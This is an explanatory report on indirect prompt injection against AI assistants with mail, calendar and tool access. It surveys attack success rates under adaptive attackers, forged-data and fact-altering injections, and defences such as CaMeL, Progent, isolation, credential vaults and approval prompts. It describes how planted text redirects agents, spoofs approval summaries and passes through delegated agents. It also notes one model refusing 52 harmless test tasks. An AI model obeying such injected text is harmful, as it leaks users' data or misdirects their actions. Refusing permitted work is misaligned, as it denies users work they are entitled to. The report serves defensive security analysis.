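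An *adaptive* test lets the attacker improve its methods by watching how models respond. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to get past published defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites their work as a reason not to rely on fixed tests. Google DeepMind had reached a similar view by May 2025, when *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) described how the company continuously runs several adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

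Anthropic's September card shows how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which improves through search, practice and human advice, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, and used it on the same scenarios. Anthropic tested each model with and without *probes*, which check a tool's results for injected instructions before the model acts on those results.

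| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Without probes, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, although the model and scenarios were the same. Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 if you see only the first result, but the second suggests the reverse.

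The figures for Fable 5.1 need careful interpretation because Anthropic's software hands a request to the older Opus 4.8 when a filter detects possible cyberattack material. In the stronger test, this happened with about 64% of requests, including all those that led to successful attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks before they reached Fable 5.1. A user who chose Fable 5.1 would still have been exposed to Opus 4.8's mistakes.

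Anthropic regards the stronger test as easier for attackers than real life, since Shade practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. Most criminals don't know how their target's assistant is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models and didn't let it adapt to the newest ones, so an attacker who could practise on the current model might have done better. The adaptive tests in the card also cover coding and controlling a computer screen, which differ from reading email through a connector. Fable 5.1's 0.0% for tool calls comes from a fixed set of attacks.

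### A privacy leak in ChatGPT

*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, May 2026) shows the same problem in a product that people use. The researchers asked a ChatGPT model, version 5.3, to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions. An injection technique known since 2022 succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3%), while their new technique succeeded in 121 of 168 (72%). Testing only the older technique would have made the chatbot look fairly safe.

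The 72% measures how often the planted text redirected the chatbot, and stealing data took further steps. The researchers demonstrated the whole theft on version 5.2, using an invented birthday that ended up in the log of a server they controlled. They did not measure how often the complete attack works.

The attacker also has to predict roughly what the user will ask. This is easy when the user wants a summary of a web page but harder when the request is open-ended. The researchers worked in Korean and tested only ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since released more resistant models.

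### When the attack changes the task

Most tests use planted instructions that give the assistant a new task, such as forwarding someone's email. An attacker can instead keep the user's task and change its result. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to record the caterer's fee from the signed quote in her notes. The caterer writes in an email that the quote leaves out a service charge, and the assistant records a higher fee. The email doesn't need to contain anything that looks like an instruction.

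An injection like this is hard to distinguish from an ordinary lie. Zhang and colleagues count text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. Ruth specified the signed quote as the source for the fee, so the caterer's email has no authority over that figure. If she had asked only what the caterer was now charging, a false figure would be misinformation, because the caterer is the right source for that answer.

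The researchers' benchmark covers office work, software projects and disputes in an online marketplace. In one case, a buyer wants a refund larger than the order record allows. They kept the task and the harmful result the same and varied the reason given in the injected text. They tested five models, first without a defence and then with a defence that tries to detect and remove injected text.

| What the planted text targets | Example in the refund case | No defence | With detection and removal |
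|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Invents a policy on repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | Warns that a smaller refund will backfire | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | Claims that the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | Claims that the recorded price leaves something out | 12.4% | 9.5% |
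| The current facts | Gives a false total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The defence removed most attacks on the assistant's goal but was much less effective against false facts, which look like the ordinary information an assistant needs. Rewording the attacks did not change this. Limiting which tools the model could use barely helped, because the model pays correct and incorrect refunds with the same tool.

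Without a defence, the average success rate across all attacks was 17.0%, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. These models are well behind current ones, so the rates themselves are probably out of date. Each test also used a task that was sure to involve the attacker's text, whereas a real attack works only if the user happens to ask for something relevant. The difference between the kinds of attack is more likely to last, because training and filters aimed at suspicious instructions are less likely to catch a plausible false figure.

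### What happens when an attacker tries again

Suppose each malicious message has a 1% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, meaning that one message's result doesn't affect or predict another's. The chance that a given message fails is 0.99, so the chance that 100 messages all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If each message succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Lowering *p* helps a great deal, but an attacker can make up for it by sending more messages.

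| Success rate per malicious message | Chance of at least one success in 100 | Messages needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 6,900 |

These are messages that contain an attack, so someone who receives 100 ordinary emails does not face a 63% risk.

The outcomes are rarely independent. If an attacker sends Ruth the same email 100 times and her assistant recognises it every time, the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. Repeated attempts also help less when the risk differs between situations. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every user faces a 1% risk from each message, or that one user in 100 has a setup that always fails and the other 99 are safe. After 100 messages, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding against a randomly chosen user in the first case, but still a 1% chance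 in the second.

A test of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 lies between these extremes. VentureBeat reported that a single attack through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. At least one success would have been almost certain if the attempts were independent, so some scenarios resisted all 200. The sample was probably small, since Anthropic's later test of this kind has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14.

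Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one message failed can improve the next, as Shade does. Once a message works, it may keep working on other people with the same assistant until the vendor blocks it. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

The expected number of victims is the number of messages multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If each of the 740,000 malicious calendar invitations that Check Point counted had carried an injection, reached an assistant and had a 0.1% chance of success, about 740 would be expected to succeed. Depending on how similar the targets were, there might be a few victims at a time, or none for months and then thousands at once.

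Probes and other filters reduce the success rate per attempt more than they reduce a persistent attacker's chance of eventually getting through. Against the stronger version of Shade, probes cut the success rate per attempt for Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes.

### Is a low rate low enough?

The falling success rates have persuaded some people that safe delegation is within reach. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios in its own software. Anthropic said Opus 5 had improved more in resistance to injection than in any other area of agent safety. Fable 5.1 then did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September's test of screen control, 0.07% of attempts against Fable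 5.1 succeeded, even without probes, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6 in February. The attackers may have differed between the two tests, but that alone can't easily explain such a large drop.

Browser attacks may still sometimes succeed, even though none did in the 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly have produced no successes. They were not a random sample, because according to Anthropic's September card, the attacks came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7. The result is therefore little evidence of how often attacks developed against a newer model would succeed.

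Others think that lower success rates do not make these systems secure. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Most of the improvements described above came later, but his objection did not depend on a particular rate. Security engineers usually want a defence that works whatever an attacker sends, as separating commands from data does against SQL injection, and no attack success rate can guarantee that.

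The companies don't promise such a defence. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 is the sceptics' best evidence, because it shows that a low rate can reflect a weak attacker. The best evidence against them is that real attackers lack many of Shade's advantages, and that few people are known to have suffered such an attack so far. Both sides could be right about different tasks. If Ruth's assistant sometimes adds a false item to her task list, she can delete it, so a success rate of 0.1% may be tolerable. But she can't undo even one attack that sends her private mail to a stranger, and the stranger can keep trying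 with almost no effort.

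## Which designs limit the damage when the model is fooled?

If some injections will always succeed, the remaining protection has to come from the software that runs the model's tool calls. OpenAI tells companies that permission controls must keep working even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Ruth's email-sorting routine met that standard, because the false caterer could only make its model choose a wrong label. An assistant that has to handle whatever she asks is harder to protect.

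### One request through CaMeL

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that chooses the actions and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system based on this idea, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a *planning model* that writes the plan, a *quarantined model* that reads untrusted text, and an *interpreter*, an ordinary program that carries out the plan.

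Suppose Ruth asks, "Send Bob the file from the meeting notes." The planning model receives only her sentence and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program to process the notes but never sees their contents.

| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What the label on the result records |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes from the meeting with Bob | Notes tool | Comes from a page that other people can edit |
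| Pick out the name of the file | Quarantined model, which has no tools | Comes from the same page |
| Look up Bob's address | Email tool | Comes from Ruth's own contacts |
| Fetch the file | Notes tool | Private, and chosen using the shared page |
| Send the file to the address | Email tool, after a policy check | – |

The interpreter attaches a label to every value and copies that label to any value derived from it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels on the inputs against a *policy*, a rule written in ordinary code. A policy might allow the assistant to email private data only to people who already have permission to read it. Bob can open the meeting notes and the file, so the email goes out.

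Suppose a contractor who can edit the notes adds an instruction to search Ruth's mail and forward it to an outside address. In an ordinary assistant, the model that reads this instruction can also call the email tools. In CaMeL, the planning model never receives it. The instruction may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, which the interpreter treats as the name of a file. The plan has no step for searching Ruth's mail, and text in the notes can't add one.

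This protection, known as *control-flow integrity*, holds however persuasive the contractor's text is, provided the planning model's own input hasn't been tampered with. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could still corrupt the plan.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark to teams of agents in which one delegates work to several specialists. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks on each of five models, with and without CaMeL around every agent. They did not enable any data policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

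| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The task figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. Only 45 tasks remain, so its drop of 6.7 points could be due to chance. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance, CaMeL cut Fable 5's completion rate from 88.4% to 67.0% and GPT-5.5's from 87.5% to 82.1%.

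CaMeL could improve security most for the older models, but it cut their usefulness by about half. The newer models lost less usefulness, but they already resisted nearly all the attacks in this test. That resistance is weak evidence that they don't need CaMeL, because a model can look safe until it faces a stronger attacker, as Opus 5 did.

Other measurements of CaMeL's usefulness vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original system completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly written cases, and it completed only 27.5% of tasks. In that test, CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, while a simpler filter cut it to 7.5% and completed 90% of tasks. The second paper's rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the filter may have let through only two more attacks than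 CaMeL.

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the tasks that failed did so because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. If a search result shows that the job needs another tool, an ordinary assistant can call it, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its plan. Ruth's request to "do what Daniel asks in his last message" is close to the worst case, because the plan depends on a message that the planning model can't read.

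### What still gets through

The contractor could leave the plan unchanged but edit the notes to name Ruth's salary letter instead of the agenda. CaMeL would then follow a valid plan and send Bob the wrong file. The label shows that the file's name came from a shared page, so a policy could block the email. But Ruth asked for whichever file the notes named, so the same policy would also block the email when the notes correctly name the agenda.

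*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a related weakness with 108 attacks that made a stranger's text look like reliable information from the tool itself, such as the name of an email's sender. Against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, these forged details succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions.

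CaMeL with no policies reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. With its normal policies on, the rate fell only to 23.1%, partly because a bug removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict mode, which also labels values that depend indirectly on untrusted data, stopped all 108 attacks. In that mode the assistant completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% with no defence.

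False information can also make a plan take the wrong branch. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL's design to agents that control a computer through its screen. Their plans had to allow for every pop-up and login page in advance, and averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. One planned step was to close any cookie notice. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it, so the attack redirected an existing step without adding a new one to the plan.

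When one agent delegates a task to another, the second can mistake untrusted text for a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked one agent to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The agent pasted the summary, including an injected instruction, into its request to a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the data to an outsider. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. No attack succeeded after the researchers made agents pass untrusted values separately from instructions. Many connectors appear to have a second AI service behind them, which could be fooled the same way if it reads a stranger's text as part of the request.

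Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not check what the assistant tells its user. A summary could repeat a false payment instruction, which Ruth might follow herself. Data can also leak indirectly. If a plan opens a web page once for each overdue invoice, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are overdue.

### Separating the apps

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built IsolateGPT, an assistant in which every app has its own model and working memory. A central program called the hub receives the user's request and sends it to the right app. When one app needs another, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the user must give permission.

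Wu and colleagues give the example of a request to email a file from a cloud drive. In an ordinary assistant, a malicious email could direct the model to fetch other documents from the drive, because both apps share a context. With isolation, the email app's model has no access to the drive and must send a request through the hub for each exchange. Wu and colleagues found no loss of functionality in their tests, and isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of queries.

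Isolation would help with nine of the 12 paths from strangers' text to an exit in Ruth's services, because those nine cross from one service to another and the hub would ask her first. The other three stay within email, the calendar, or the task list and the routine that posts from it. The email path is probably the most dangerous of the 12, because her mailbox by itself has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

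Isolation also does little to stop false content in a permitted exchange. In the test by Choi and colleagues, 40.7% of forged details still worked against IsolateGPT.

### Permissions for one task

Ruth's request to move a meeting required changing one event and creating one task, but her connections allowed the assistant to do far more. A second set of permissions, checked for each tool call, can reduce this excess access without changing her access tokens.

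*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write these permissions from the user's request. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive. For Ruth's request, the rules might allow searching tomorrow's calendar, moving one event to Thursday at three, and adding one task. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any that matches none of them, so an instruction in the event's description to send email would have no effect.

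Progent can also handle requests that are too open-ended for a fixed plan. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the language model proposes new rules that allow this.

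A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't, they need approval. If they only remove permissions, such as by limiting Slack messages to the user's own account, they take effect immediately. An injected email may fool the model into proposing a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, but the solver will detect that this rule adds a permission.

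The solver can't determine whether an added permission is a good idea, so Shi and colleagues ran their main test as if a careless user approved every one. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little change in usefulness, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of rule changes added permissions. When a person reviewed these and the initial rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

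These tests used GPT-4o and known attacks. Of the attacks that used the forged details, 22.2% got past Progent, because the rules did not always restrict the input the attacker had changed. The assistant still completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions by the data they cover. A calendar permission can be limited to a year, month or day, and to an action such as reading or creating. In the paper's demonstration, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could not read July or create an event on June 29. When the software blocks a call, the agent can ask the user for the missing permission or look for another way to proceed. One experimental mode grants whatever permissions the agent needs, and Sharma and Grossman describe it as not secure at all.

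AC4A requires each app's developer to write code that identifies the data every operation touches. Even correct permissions can reveal a little more than intended. For example, an agent allowed to see one week of a calendar learns something about the next week if an event repeats weekly. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a game and a flight booking but did not measure its resistance to attacks.

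### Limits on where data can go

When an assistant follows an injected instruction to collect private mail, the software can limit the harm by not sending the mail anywhere new. Ruth might allow messages only to people she has written to before, and stop the assistant from opening links she didn't supply. The limit has to cover every way data can leave, including calendar events, images and file uploads.

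Strict limits also block some legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allows payments only to approved recipients, using the banking part of AgentDojo. The gateway blocked seven calls caused by injected text, but also one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Blocking that payment cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, which implies that there were only about five of them. Neither of the two models had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this test it reduced task completion with no measured benefit.

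An approved destination can also be the wrong one. *NOMOS* (2026) tested rules that software compiled from written policies. Without the rules, attacks on the same banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time against one model and 44.1% against another. With them, AgentDojo's scoring recorded no successes, but injected text still diverted some payments to recipients the user already knew. For Ruth, a list of known contacts would block the false caterer but not a colleague's hijacked account.

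### Credentials the model never sees

A credential vault stores access tokens and keys outside the part of the system where the agent works. The agent names the connector it wants to use, and the vault adds the credential to the request on its way to the service. Even if an attacker takes full control of the agent through injected text, the agent has no token to reveal.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their company, Corvic, on September 27, 2026. They ran code in the agent's environment and looked for credentials in its settings, files and the requests it prepared. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach a credential to a request going to the wrong destination. All 16 checks had the expected result, including one in which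 the code used a GitHub account without holding a token.

The researchers assessed function separately from security, and one connector did not work. The vault put the key for an economic data service in a header, while the service expected it elsewhere in the request. No credential leaked, but the connector was useless until someone corrected the setting. The vendor's sixteen checks on two connectors are encouraging but don't show how well the vault would withstand a determined attacker. For example, the researchers did not test redirected requests.

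A vault, like OpenAI's practice of keeping tokens out of prompts, protects more against theft than against misuse. The researchers used their own judgement to score each threat out of 25 before and after adding the vault. The score for pasting a key into a chat fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but the score for a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

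### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a simpler rule for developers, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), on October 31, 2025. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reproduces part of the text, lists three properties and says that an agent should have at most two of them in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

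The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a file. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve what the agent does, according to Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*.

Ruth's request to move her meeting already breaks the rule, because the assistant read an event description that someone else could have written, had access to her private calendar, and changed an event. To follow the rule without asking for her approval, the assistant would have to give up one of these three properties in each session.

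| What Ruth gives up | What the assistant can still do | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Rearrange events and send messages using only what she wrote | Help with incoming mail, invitations and shared pages |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Read web pages and fill in public forms | Use of her mailbox, calendar and notes |
| Changes and outside messages | Search and summarise her mail and calendar | Replies, moved meetings and new tasks |

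Better tools can sometimes avoid the loss. If the calendar tool returned only an event's identifier, time and attendees, the assistant could find the meeting with Daniel without reading anything the organiser had typed, and then move it without breaking the rule.

The limit to one session is a weakness, because a stranger's text can remain in the assistant's memory or in Ruth's task list and take effect in a later session that appears to contain no untrusted text. A developer would have to treat memory and any stored text from strangers as untrusted too.

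The diagram in Conffab's version goes too far by marking every pair of properties as safe. An agent with no access to private data can still post abuse publicly if it follows instructions on a web page. Evoke Security (2025) also found the rule's logic faulty, citing Meta's own example of an email assistant that summarises messages from various senders and sends replies. Meta warns developers not to treat the rule as sufficient.

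### The designs compared

The rates for forged details come from the test by Choi and colleagues, which used the same model and attacks for every design.

| Design | What it relies on | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | Honest requests and tool descriptions | Tool calls that the plan lacks; 25.0% of forged details still worked | About 7 to 40 points of task completion, depending on the model |
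| CaMeL in strict mode | The same, plus complete and correct policies | All 108 forged details as well | Completion fell from 86.5% to 36.5% |
| IsolateGPT | Sensible answers when apps ask to work together | Unapproved exchanges between apps; 40.7% of forged details still worked | Under 30% more time for most queries |
| Progent | Rules that fit the task | Calls outside the rules; 22.2% of forged details still worked | Completion fell from 86.5% to 81.4% |
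| AC4A | Apps that identify the data each operation touches | Access to anything the user didn't name | Work for developers and more requests for permission |
| Outbound limits | A list with no unsafe destinations | Sending to new places | Completion fell from 100% to 80% in one small test |
| Credential vault | Correct settings for each service | Theft of credentials through the model | Some connectors may fail until someone corrects them |
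| Rule of Two | Sessions that start clean | Unapproved use of all three properties together | One of the three properties |

The designs protect different things, so a vendor could combine several. For example, a vendor could add a vault and a list of allowed recipients to Progent without changing the model. Only CaMeL's strict mode fully stopped the forged details, and it cost far more than any other design in that test.

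### What has reached products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or services the agent can reach, and 14 let them write policies. None labelled data by how much the agent should trust it, although eight academic papers had proposed ways to do so. CaMeL's policies depend on such labels. No product used a separate model to check each action against the user's original request, although the idea is popular in research.

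The 14 products with policies are less like Progent than they sound, because many of their policies are plain-language instructions, such as the project rules file that Claude Code reads. The model has to interpret and obey these instructions, so an injection that fools the model can defeat the policy too. Most of the products that Wang and colleagues name are coding agents, and assistants connected to mail and calendars may differ.

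Outbound limits and separate storage for credentials have been more widely adopted. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Notion's web access controls are examples of the first, and OpenAI's storage of connector credentials is an example of the second. Both measures are fairly easy to add to an existing assistant, whereas CaMeL changes how the assistant plans its work.

OpenAI's browser Atlas also uses a simple defence against forged details. It gives each element on a web page an unpredictable identifier, which an attacker can't copy in advance. Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to the names of data fields in their test and cut the success rate of forged details from 49.1% to 28.7%. The assistant still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks.

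### Do strict designs remove the point of an assistant?

People connect an assistant so they can give it loosely worded jobs and let it work out the steps. An assistant that completed 36.5% of those jobs would lose most of its users, who might then switch to one with no such protection. The protection makes the assistant less useful for the requests where it has the greatest advantage over a fixed routine.

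However, the 36.5% comes from one strict setting on one model. Progent lost about five points in the same test, and CaMeL without policies loses less with models that plan well. Ruth could also recover some of the lost flexibility by splitting a request in two. She could ask what Daniel wants, read the answer, and then tell the assistant in her own words what to do. The planning model would then have a trusted instruction, though Ruth would have to write one more sentence. This doesn't work for jobs that run while she is asleep.

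In the benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5's task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with CaMeL, and no attack had succeeded without it. However, the benchmark used known attacks, and CaMeL is meant to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Vendors therefore have to decide whether to accept a certain loss in completed tasks for an uncertain gain in security.

Safeguards can vary by action. Tallam and Miller suggest light checks for reading ordinary data, a confirmation for changes within the user's own account, and full checks for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Ruth's assistant could then search her mail as freely as it does now, provided it couldn't open links or load images while searching. It would need a fixed plan only to send, delete or pay, where a mistake would harm her more than a refused request.

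## How much can approval prompts and settings protect a user?

Many assistants ask the user for approval before making a tool call. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 did this. If the caterer's email leads Ruth's assistant to try to forward her mail, an approval prompt gives her a last chance to refuse. Prompts can't help with a routine that runs while she is asleep unless the routine waits for her approval, and few public n8n templates do.

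### What a confirmation can check

After Rehberger's 2023 attack, Zapier moved approval to its own website. ChatGPT could still send Zapier a request to fetch an email, but the user had to approve it on Zapier's page. A stranger's text could influence the model, but it couldn't change that page or approve the request.

Saif complained in *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that approving each request on Zapier's site made the experience worse. Saif asked whether anyone had found a middle ground for plugins that handle email, but nobody who replied had.

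A prompt can show the user three things about a tool call, and each can reveal a different problem.

| What the prompt shows | What Ruth might catch | What she might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The action | An email, when she asked only to move a meeting | A wrong change made with the right tool |
| The recipient | An address she doesn't know | A colleague's hijacked account |
| The data | Private messages in the text | A file with a harmless name and private contents |

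An approval prompt is useful only if it describes the call that will run. Many products take the description from the model or from labels on a web page, and an attacker can influence both. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks, called "Lies-in-the-Loop". The attacker may push the dangerous part of a request out of view or get the model to write a misleading summary, so the user approves something other than what runs.

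Their alternative, built for assistants that control a browser, takes the recipient, amount and file from the form the browser is about to submit. It shows them in the browser's own interface, which a web page can't alter, and indicates whether those details came from the user's request or from the page. It blocks the action unless the user approves, and checks just before the action runs that nothing has changed since the approval. Gemini lacked a reliable link of this kind between approval and action in the notification attack, where a "Yes" to a harmless question counted as permission for something else.

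Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios with five open-weight models. It cut the attack success rate from between 68% and 100%, depending on the model, to zero, and the assistant completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card in place. A simulated user answered the prompts, so the result shows that the card gave accurate information but not that people would read it.

### When every step looks harmless

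Even an accurate approval prompt can leave out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, so the user can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the report.

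The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
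| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, though people took longer and refused slightly more safe requests. After adjustment, the final redesign reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the data are also consistent with a small increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

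Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Ruth might see hundreds of harmless requests before an unsafe one.

### How people answer prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

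The respondents were describing their own behavior, and they are probably less careful than they say. Most of them (58.9%) also said they would never let an agent see email or other personal information, which is the kind of access Ruth has granted.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like Ruth. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

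One group approved or refused every action. For the second, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest, including all seven extra actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Extra actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
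| The user, every time | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected, even though they felt as much in control as the others. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 67% of the extra actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

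Part of that gap may be a selection effect, because a participant who chose "never" for private data got no prompt about it. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, to bring its size closer to the others, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

The extra actions were not attacks, and approving them wasn't always a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. More worryingly, 35% also let it read private messages the task did not require.

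### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic has published figures from actual use, but only for its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they evidently read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

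Many users avoid approval prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline often called *approval fatigue*.

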